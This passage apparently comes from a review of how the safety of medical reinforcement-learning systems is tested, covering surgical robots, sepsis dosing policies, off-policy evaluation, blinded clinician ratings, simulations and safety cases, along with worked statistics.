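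University of Michigan's *Bile duct injury rates higher from robotic assisted cholecystectomy* reports that bile duct injuries are more common in robotic gallbladder removal than in conventional keyhole surgery, regardless of patients' risk factors. Surgical robots filter out hand tremor, but this steadiness wasn't enough to bring injuries down to the keyhole rate, possibly because surgeons had less practice with the robot.

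Small studies can't establish whether skill learned from surgeons amounts to safety, because major injuries are rare. At the rates cited by Jin and colleagues, researchers would need about 2,800 to 6,700 operations to expect ten major injuries, and would expect none in 54.

### Links between technique and recovery

More common outcomes are easier to study. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* lists an early example, in which robot motion data from 78 prostate operations predicted whether patients would stay in hospital for more than two days, with a reported accuracy of 87.2%. However, length of stay is a weak measure of harm because it also depends on how busy the ward is.

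Later work, including *Surgical gestures as a method to quantify surgical performance* (Ma, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022), used gestures to predict recovery. Li, Matsumoto and colleagues automated the labelling of gestures with a system called Frame-to-Outcome (F2O), which analyses the part of a prostate removal in which the surgeon tries to save the nerves needed for erections. They had 294 videos from 23 surgeons at four centres, and data on whether 138 patients had recovered erectile function after a year. Predictions from F2O's labels were 79% accurate, compared with 75% from human labels.

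The range of uncertainty for F2O's accuracy runs from 67% to 91%. How impressive 79% is also depends on how many patients recovered, because if 70% of them had the same result, a model that always predicted that result would be right 70% of the time. (Cedars-Sinai's *AI Analyzes Surgical Technique to Improve Prostate Cancer Care* (2026) describes 294 operations for training and 29 more for testing. In the paper, 294 is the total number of videos, and each shows only one side of the prostate.)

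Patients tended to recover better when surgeons spent longer peeling and spreading tissue, and worse when surgeons more often used heat to cut or to stop bleeding. Recovery also tended to be better after procedures that took longer or involved more camera movement. A score that rewards speed and economy of motion would therefore tend to rank surgeons lower when their patients recovered better.

This is some of the best evidence that recordings of technique contain information about harm to patients, but it has statistical problems. The researchers tested whether 2,484 features were linked to recovery. Even if none were, about 124 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They point out that 25 features were among the top 50 for both F2O and the human labels, with very similar effects. But both sets of labels describe the same patients, so a chance link in one set would probably appear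 in the other.

The direction of cause is also unclear. Surgeons use heat when there is bleeding, and bleeding may be a sign of a difficult operation. The team's earlier work found that patient characteristics added very little to the predictions, which is somewhat reassuring. Andrew Hung, the study's corresponding author, hopes that surgeons will learn from these patterns. A trial in which surgeons deliberately changed their technique would be a much stronger test.

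Erectile recovery would be an incomplete measure of safety even if the link were causal. A surgeon can protect the nerves by cutting closer to the prostate, at the risk of leaving cancer behind, and a reward based only on erectile function would favour doing so. F2O's developers also acknowledge that it may miss rare events.

### When imitation beats reinforcement learning

Other researchers judge a surgical model by whether it predicts what surgeons do next. In *When Imitation Learning outperforms Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Action Planning*, Boels, Robertshaw and colleagues (2025) trained models on 40 videos of gallbladder operations and tested them on ten. They described each action by its instrument, verb and target, which gave 100 possible combinations. They scored the models by mean average precision, which is high when a model ranks the surgeon's actual actions above the alternatives.

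| Method | Score 1 second ahead | Score 10 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 33.6% | 29.2% |
| Imitation with IRL | 32.1% | 28.1% |
| Imitation with RL on video | 22.6% | 15.9% |
| RL in a learned simulation | 14.0% | 3.1% |

Scoring a policy against surgeons' actions favours imitation by design. Suppose it is equally safe to clip the duct or the artery first, and surgeons clip the duct first 80% of the time. A policy that always clips the artery first would be just as safe, but its choices would differ from theirs in 80% of operations. Boels and colleagues argue that RL may have found valid alternatives of this kind, which the test counted as errors.

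Their set-up makes that explanation doubtful. They rewarded the RL policies for similarity to the surgeons' actions, not for good patient outcomes, so a policy that scored 3.1% did badly by the standard it was meant to meet. The other causes they suggest, such as too little feedback during training and a poor description of the state, seem more likely. They don't report asking surgeons whether any of the unmatched predictions would have been safe.

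The IRL version gives no clearer evidence about safety. To train it, Boels and colleagues generated bad examples that departed from what the surgeons did, so the reward scored any departure as worse, whether or not it was dangerous.

Like action matching, the score does not account for harm. A model that was very poor at predicting when to cut the duct would lose only about a percentage point. Boels and colleagues suggest that imitation may be safer because it stays close to expert behaviour. That is reasonable if the experts are safe, but a model that imitated the surgeons in Sichuan would usually cut without the critical view.

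### The Johns Hopkins gallbladder robot

Imitation has also produced an impressive surgical robot. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that their system completed its part of a gallbladder removal on all eight pig organs in the test, without human help. The robot had to place three clips on each of the two tubes attached to the gallbladder, then cut the tubes. The organs were outside the body and new to the robot. The system doesn't use a reward function. One model turns video into an instruction in words, such as moving the left gripper closer, and another turns the instruction into movement.

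*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the paper on a surgical robot's training data, reports that two non-clinical research assistants gave the demonstrations after a surgical resident had trained them. One of them supplied about 94% of the 18,343 demonstrations. Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*, a copy of the university's announcement, instead describes training on videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons. The robot may well have learned excellent clipping from the assistants, but they are a poor source for an experienced surgeon's judgement about when to clip.

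The team made much of that judgement before the recordings began. They dissected each training organ until the critical view of safety was visible, and excluded about 10% of organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. The demonstrations label the tubes as left and right, and the left one is only "typically" the duct. A policy could therefore learn to start on the left without learning to tell a duct from an artery. If the team chose and prepared the eight test organs in the same way, the test didn't measure whether the robot could recognise dangerous anatomy or decide that it wasn't yet safe to cut.

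The test included some safety-related behaviour. In a video on the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier wrongly reaches for both tubes at once, and the system corrects it so that it clips only one. The training data included 5,155 demonstrations of how to recover from a bad starting position, and the robot also coped when the team used red dye to imitate blood. But every recovery demonstration ended with the task completed, so none taught the robot to stop and call a surgeon.

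In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), the roboticist Axel Krieger said that a supervising surgeon could always take over, which leaves the decision to stop with a human. He also said that the robot was slower than the one surgeon his team compared it with but moved more smoothly, which he took as an early sign that it was approaching expert level. Smoother movement may be a sign of expert handling, but the straight path in the duct example was also smoother, so smoothness alone does not show that a movement is safe.

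Krieger described the study as a test of feasibility, which eight successes are enough to show, but they are far too few to show that the robot is safe. A robot with a true failure rate of 31% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The team would need about 830 consecutive operations without a bile duct injury to show with 95% confidence that the robot's injury rate is below 0.36%, the upper figure Jin and colleagues cite for human surgeons. Those operations would also have to include the abnormal anatomy that the training data left out.

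## How the match with clinicians' safety judgement is tested

To check whether a reward function agrees with clinicians about safety, researchers usually test the policy trained on it rather than the function itself, because they can compare a policy's recommendations with hospital records, guidelines or doctors' opinions. Tests that need only a dataset reveal the least about safety, and the more informative ones take many hours of clinicians' time.

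### Agreement with recorded decisions

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses three versions of action matching to compare sepsis policies with clinicians: how often the policy picks the clinician's dose, what probability it gives to that dose, and how far its probabilities for all 25 dose combinations differ from the clinicians'. A policy that gives the clinician's dose a 45% probability and a neighbouring dose 55% gets no credit under the first version but some under the second.

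Developers can train a policy to do well on any of these tests. *From Black Box to Bedside* reports that agreement with clinicians rose from 23% to 91% when the training also rewarded copying them, with no fall in the policy's estimated value. This supports Chang and colleagues' warning that a good score may mainly reflect copying.

### Why off-policy estimates inherit the reward

Nobody can responsibly try an untested policy on patients, so researchers estimate its results from patients whom doctors treated in their own way. This is called off-policy evaluation. One common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy:

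estimated value = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Gᵢ is the total reward for patient i. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the new policy would choose that patient's treatments, divided by the probability that doctors would. Suppose doctors wait to treat 20% of patients with a MAP of 55, and the new policy always waits. Each untreated patient then has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and each treated patient a weight of 0. After five separate decisions like this, doctors have waited every time for only about one patient in 3,125, and that patient has a weight of 3,125.

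The estimate can therefore depend on very few people. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used a registry of 129,000 patients to study drugs that prevent clots after a stroke. Doctors chose one of the options only 2.5% of the time. The effective sample size fell to 0.21%, and at that rate 129,000 patients give about as much information as 270. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a related problem, first raised by Jeter and colleagues. Very ill patients often do badly on the usual treatments, so a rare treatment can look better because a few people happened to survive it.

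Other methods avoid the extreme weights. Fitted Q evaluation estimates the long-run value of each action from the records, and doubly robust methods combine this kind of estimate with weighting. Many researchers now report results from more than one method. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tested a policy in which a language model proposes doses and a separate model chooses among them by estimated long-term value. The doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.214 higher than that of the clinicians, and fitted Q evaluation gave a consistent result. In a review of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) regards agreement between methods as a useful check but warns that the methods share assumptions.

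They also share the reward. In the formula above, the reward appears only in G, and nothing in the calculation can show that it is wrong. In an invented example, 90% of patients survive under policy X and 35% have a sudden jump in vasopressor dose, while 89% survive under policy Y and 3% have a jump. If survival is worth 100 points and nothing else counts, X scores 90 and Y scores 89. Subtracting 10 points for each patient with a jump changes the scores to 86.5 for X and 88.7 for Y. Y now scores higher, although the patients and their weights are the same in both calculations. Neither result shows whether the 10-point penalty matches clinicians' judgement.

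Results from real data vary in the same way. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment with deep reinforcement* compares policies trained on seven variants of a reward. Their estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for the clinicians, so changing the reward was apparently enough to make a policy better or worse than the clinicians. *Position* (2024), which calls for reassessing RL for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data. The results varied with the measure and with how the problem was set up, and random policies sometimes beat trained ones.

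### Checking against guidelines

Clinical guidelines provide a standard that doesn't depend on the reward. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) used a guideline to check two models trained on MIMIC-III. Neither model inferred a reward from clinicians' decisions. The first learned to copy clinicians and received the patient's previous doses as input. The second combined reinforcement learning with some copying, without access to those doses.

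The first model was better by the usual measures. Its average squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the second, and its value by fitted Q evaluation was slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4. Ren and Liao then took the recorded patients, replaced their lactate with each of 15 levels from low to very high, and left everything else unchanged. Sepsis guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment, so they expected treatment to increase with it. The second model's doses rose by about 10%, but the first model's fell by about 15% before partly recovering at the highest levels.

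Ren and Liao's explanation is that doctors often stop vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and such patients tend to have high lactate. The model may have learned to withdraw treatment from anyone with high lactate. This is plausible, but the data didn't identify patients in comfort care, so they couldn't confirm it. If they are right, the doctors' decisions were sound, but the model learned something dangerous from them because the records didn't include the reason for stopping treatment.

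Their second test lowered blood pressure, first alone and then while also raising heart rate and lactate. The combination would normally worry a doctor more. The second model increased vasopressors more steeply for the combination, whereas the first responded almost identically to both. On patients from MIMIC-IV, the first model even gave lower doses when the other signs were also bad.

These tests take little effort to run and would work just as well on a policy trained from an inferred reward. However, they check the direction of a response much better than its size. The guidelines don't establish whether a 10% increase is enough, and a patient whose lactate changes while everything else stays the same may not resemble any real patient. The lactate test also measured fluid and vasopressor together, so it doesn't support the paper's more specific claim that the first model reduced vasopressors.

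### Asking clinicians without showing them the answer

A clinician can inspect the reward directly if it is simple enough to read. This can expose an absurd value, but a clinician who has already seen a number may find reasons for it, as the single intensivist did with Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's cut-off of 47. Having clinicians rate possible treatments before they see any of the system's output avoids this problem.

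In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked five intensive care doctors, each with at least 15 years' experience, to read six difficult cases based on real MIMIC-IV patients. The doctors rated all 88 possible treatments from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing what the AI recommended. If their ratings of a treatment differed by more than three points, as happened for 28 treatments, they discussed it and agreed on a score. Each of the other treatments was given its median rating.

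The AI looked up 100 similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them, so the study didn't test an inferred reward. In 6,928 patients, the reward estimated by importance sampling was 2.97 higher for the AI than for the original doctors, with an uncertainty range of 1.22 to 4.61. That reward was written by hand, with 15 points for survival, minus 15 for death, and small amounts for changes in organ failure.

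The AI did less well in the experts' ratings. Doctors working without it chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, but they would have chosen one only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the AI. The researchers had deliberately picked hard cases, so this doesn't mean the AI was worse for ordinary patients. There was some warning of this result in the off-policy estimates, though not in the overall one. The AI's estimated value was below the doctors' in three of the four groups of complex patients, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

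Ratings are useful only if the raters agree to some extent, and simple percentages exaggerate their agreement when most actions are safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two clinicians independently judge the same 100 actions:

| | Second clinician: unsafe | Second clinician: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician: unsafe | 10 | 6 |
| First clinician: safe | 4 | 80 |

They agree on 90 actions. The first calls 16% unsafe and the second 14%, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.16 × 0.14 + 0.84 × 0.86, or 74.5%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

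κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

If the two clinicians had each flagged five of the 100 actions as unsafe, with no overlap, they would still have agreed on 90, with a kappa of −0.05. A reward function that rated every action safe would agree with the first clinician on 84% of actions but have a kappa of zero.

Kappa between clinicians also gives a reasonable target for the reward, because no reward can match every clinician when they disagree with each other. The Glasgow consultants reached only 0.38 on a similar scale when they rated how ill patients were, and the surgeons in Tel Aviv disagreed on a quarter of operations.

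### Hazard scenarios and the rule of three

Using hazard scenarios, such as the four that Festor and colleagues wrote for the AI Clinician, researchers can check hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions with only a few hours of expert time. The check covers only the dangers described in the scenarios.

A policy that makes no hazardous recommendations in 300 independent cases could still make them at a true rate of about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the upper 95% confidence bound is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3 divided by the number of cases. At a rate of 1%, the policy would make 1,000 hazardous recommendations in every 100,000.

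The cases must be independent and must include the danger being tested. Three hundred hourly decisions about five patients are much closer to five cases than to 300. If only three of 300 separate patients had a MAP below 55, the test would provide almost no evidence about untreated low blood pressure, because even with no hazardous choices in those three cases, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be 63%. (This comes from solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05, since the rule of three is inaccurate for such small numbers.) A better test would draw all 300 cases from patients for whom a hazardous choice is a real possibility.

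Passing a check for listed hazards doesn't show that the reward is right. A developer can add a filter that blocks those hazards, and the policy will then have no violations even if the reward ranks an overdose above the correct dose. To test the reward, researchers need to check how it ranks actions before the filter is applied.

### Simulation at the bedside

Written cases leave out much of what a doctor would notice at the bedside. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, simulated a patient's room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six simulated patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. In each trial, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change the doses. The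 doctors also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

The researchers wrote the supposed AI recommendations themselves instead of taking them from a real system such as the AI Clinician, which they had worked on. They made 76 of the 228 recommendations unsafe by choosing extreme doses. One of these was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

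Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would therefore have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe ones go ahead, although some doctors asked for a senior opinion. The paper's summary compares 92% for unsafe recommendations with 29% for safe ones, but only the 92% includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Doctors asked for one after 36% of safe recommendations, so the comparable figure for safe recommendations is at least 36%.

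The nurse then made three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two junior doctors gave in and let it proceed.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of the doctors looked. They fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. Their attention to the explanations beside the advice did not clearly increase, though the sample was too small to rule out an increase. One explanation described the difference in Q between the recommended dose and the alternatives. Explaining a recommendation in terms of the reward may therefore not be enough to make doctors notice that the reward is wrong.

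Asking doctors whether to stop a recommendation is a good way to collect safety judgements, because it separates recommendations they would merely not choose from those they consider dangerous. However, the simulation was calmer than a real ward, where other patients compete for doctors' attention. It also measured how well doctors catch bad advice, not how often a real system gives it.

Surgeons may find checking even harder. In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier experiments on whether people can spot a mismatch between a robot's map and the patient's anatomy. In spine surgery, people could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough to catch a misplaced instrument.

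### Silent and live use

In silent use, a hospital runs the system on current patients without showing its recommendations to the staff treating them. Researchers can then compare the recommendations with doctors' decisions that day and ask about the differences while the doctors still remember their reasons. This would help supply context that is missing from old records.

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, propose a similar comparison for live use. The doctor enters a dose, sees the system's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. They aim to measure how much the system influences doctors, but the first dose would also record what the doctor chose unprompted. That choice wouldn't show whether the doctor thought the alternatives were unsafe, so researchers would have to ask about that separately.

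Blinded ratings are better evidence than a live trial of whether a reward matches what clinicians consider safe. A trial tests clinicians' judgement fairly indirectly, since a policy could save lives with doses that most doctors would call reckless, or agree with doctors completely and do no measurable good. Live trials are still the only good way to find out whether patients benefit. The 2025 simulation paper cites an alert for kidney injury that performed well on old data but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

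### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for medical RL in six rungs, each building on those below. The last column shows where the tests described above fall on these rungs.

| Rung | What researchers need to establish | Where the tests fit |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The states, actions and reward make clinical sense | Clinicians inspect the reward or give blinded ratings |
| Identification | Old records can support the comparison | Checks for missing context and rare treatments |
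| Estimation | The policy should improve outcomes | Off-policy evaluation |
| Stress testing | The result survives plausible changes | Hazard scenarios, changes to lactate |
| Prospective study | The system helps in real work | Simulation, silent use, live trials |
| Lifecycle | It continues to help after launch | Monitoring and repeated checks |

The match with clinicians' judgement belongs mainly at the lowest level of testing. Zhao's review recommends that developers document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules nobody may break. It also recommends changing the definition of the reward as a main part of the analysis. If a small change leads to a very different policy, the researchers have found a problem with the reward rather than the best policy.

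Most published work skips the most basic stage of testing. Zhao finds many studies that learn a policy from one or two intensive care databases and report its estimated value, but few that test it in practice. An inferred reward may make skipping that stage more tempting, because it seems to have clinicians' approval already.

### Where a safety case would need this evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Jia and colleagues wrote one for the sepsis system whose hand-written reward had led to sudden vasopressor changes. The top claim is that the risk of giving fluid and vasopressors for sepsis is controlled. The argument divides this claim by drug, then by hazard, and then by the barriers against each hazard. For sudden dose changes, the barriers include staff training, the infusion pump's alarm, and the design and testing of the model. The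 evidence for the testing is the number of patients with a maximum dose jump under clinicians and under each policy.

An intensive care consultant, two safety engineers and two machine learning engineers identified the hazards by going through the treatment process with prompts such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect". They left out the prompt "early" because researchers are still studying whether to give vasopressors sooner. This was sensible, but it means the safety case does not assess the judgement of doctors who treat early to keep a wider safety margin. That judgement is also hard to represent with IRL.

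The safety case's main requirement is that sudden changes in the recommended dose must be close to what clinicians do. The team considered the revised policy's 8% close enough to the clinicians' 3%, but had not defined "close" in advance. Anyone who thinks clinicians themselves change doses too abruptly would also object to using their practice as the standard.

Another requirement is an appropriate reward function that recognises the desired clinical outcome, and the hazard analysis lists a coarse reward as a possible cause of sudden changes. The evidence offered is that the reward uses survival, lactate and the SOFA score, much as an earlier model did. This describes the reward but doesn't show that it is appropriate. If a developer replaced it with an inferred reward, the safety case would need evidence here that the new reward matches clinicians' judgement. Action matching wouldn't be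 enough, since Chang and colleagues' two opposite rewards had almost the same score. Without better evidence, the argument would have to rely more on the other barriers, including a doctor who notices the bad advice.

### A direct test

A direct test of an inferred reward could combine the best parts of these studies:

1. Fix the reward, and the model of how patients respond to treatment, before collecting any ratings.
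2. Choose several hundred cases from different patients. Include many rare and dangerous ones, as well as cases like a MAP of 60, where careful doctors differ.
3. For each case, list several treatments, including some that doctors almost never give.
4. Ask at least five clinicians, who have seen neither the reward nor its recommendations, to rate each treatment alone and without time pressure. They should say separately which treatment they prefer and which they would stop as unsafe.
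5. Compare the reward's ranking of the treatments with each clinician's, and compare the clinicians with one another before they discuss anything.
6. Report the dangerous cases separately, so that hundreds of easy ones can't hide a bad result.

The ranking in step 5 should use Q, the long-run value, because clinicians consider likely consequences when they rate a treatment. But ranking by Q alone would not detect a reward that puts its penalties in the wrong place. Rewards A and B in the earlier example give the same difference in Q between treating and waiting at 55, and their results differ only when the risk of waiting changes. So for some cases, clinicians should be asked what they would do if, say, better monitoring cut that risk from 30% to 10%. They should also rank some patients' conditions by danger, without considering treatment.

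If the clinicians' average kappa with one another were 0.6 and the reward's average kappa with them were 0.55, the reward would agree with the clinicians nearly as well as they agree with one another. A kappa of 0.2 would be a clear failure, even if the policy matched 75% of recorded actions. The researchers should run the same comparison for a simple severity score and a short hand-written reward. If these did as well, there would be little reason to use inverse reinforcement learning.

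Collecting the ratings might take less time than it seems. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, a panel of five doctors covered 88 treatments, and the 228 other participants took a median of 106 seconds per decision. At two minutes per treatment, one doctor could rate 300 treatments in ten hours.

Sivaraman and colleagues come closest to this test, with blinded experts, a scale from harm to help, and cases chosen for their difficulty. But they tested recommendations from a model of mortality, not an inferred reward, and the experts settled their largest disagreements through discussion before the final scores. Among the IRL studies, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez asked one clinician, who saw the reward first. The studies by Yu, Chang, Bovenzi, Benac and their colleagues relied on action matching, normal ranges, patient outcomes or simulations. Someone may have run a full test of an inferred reward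 elsewhere, but papers that publish one do not yet normally include such a test.
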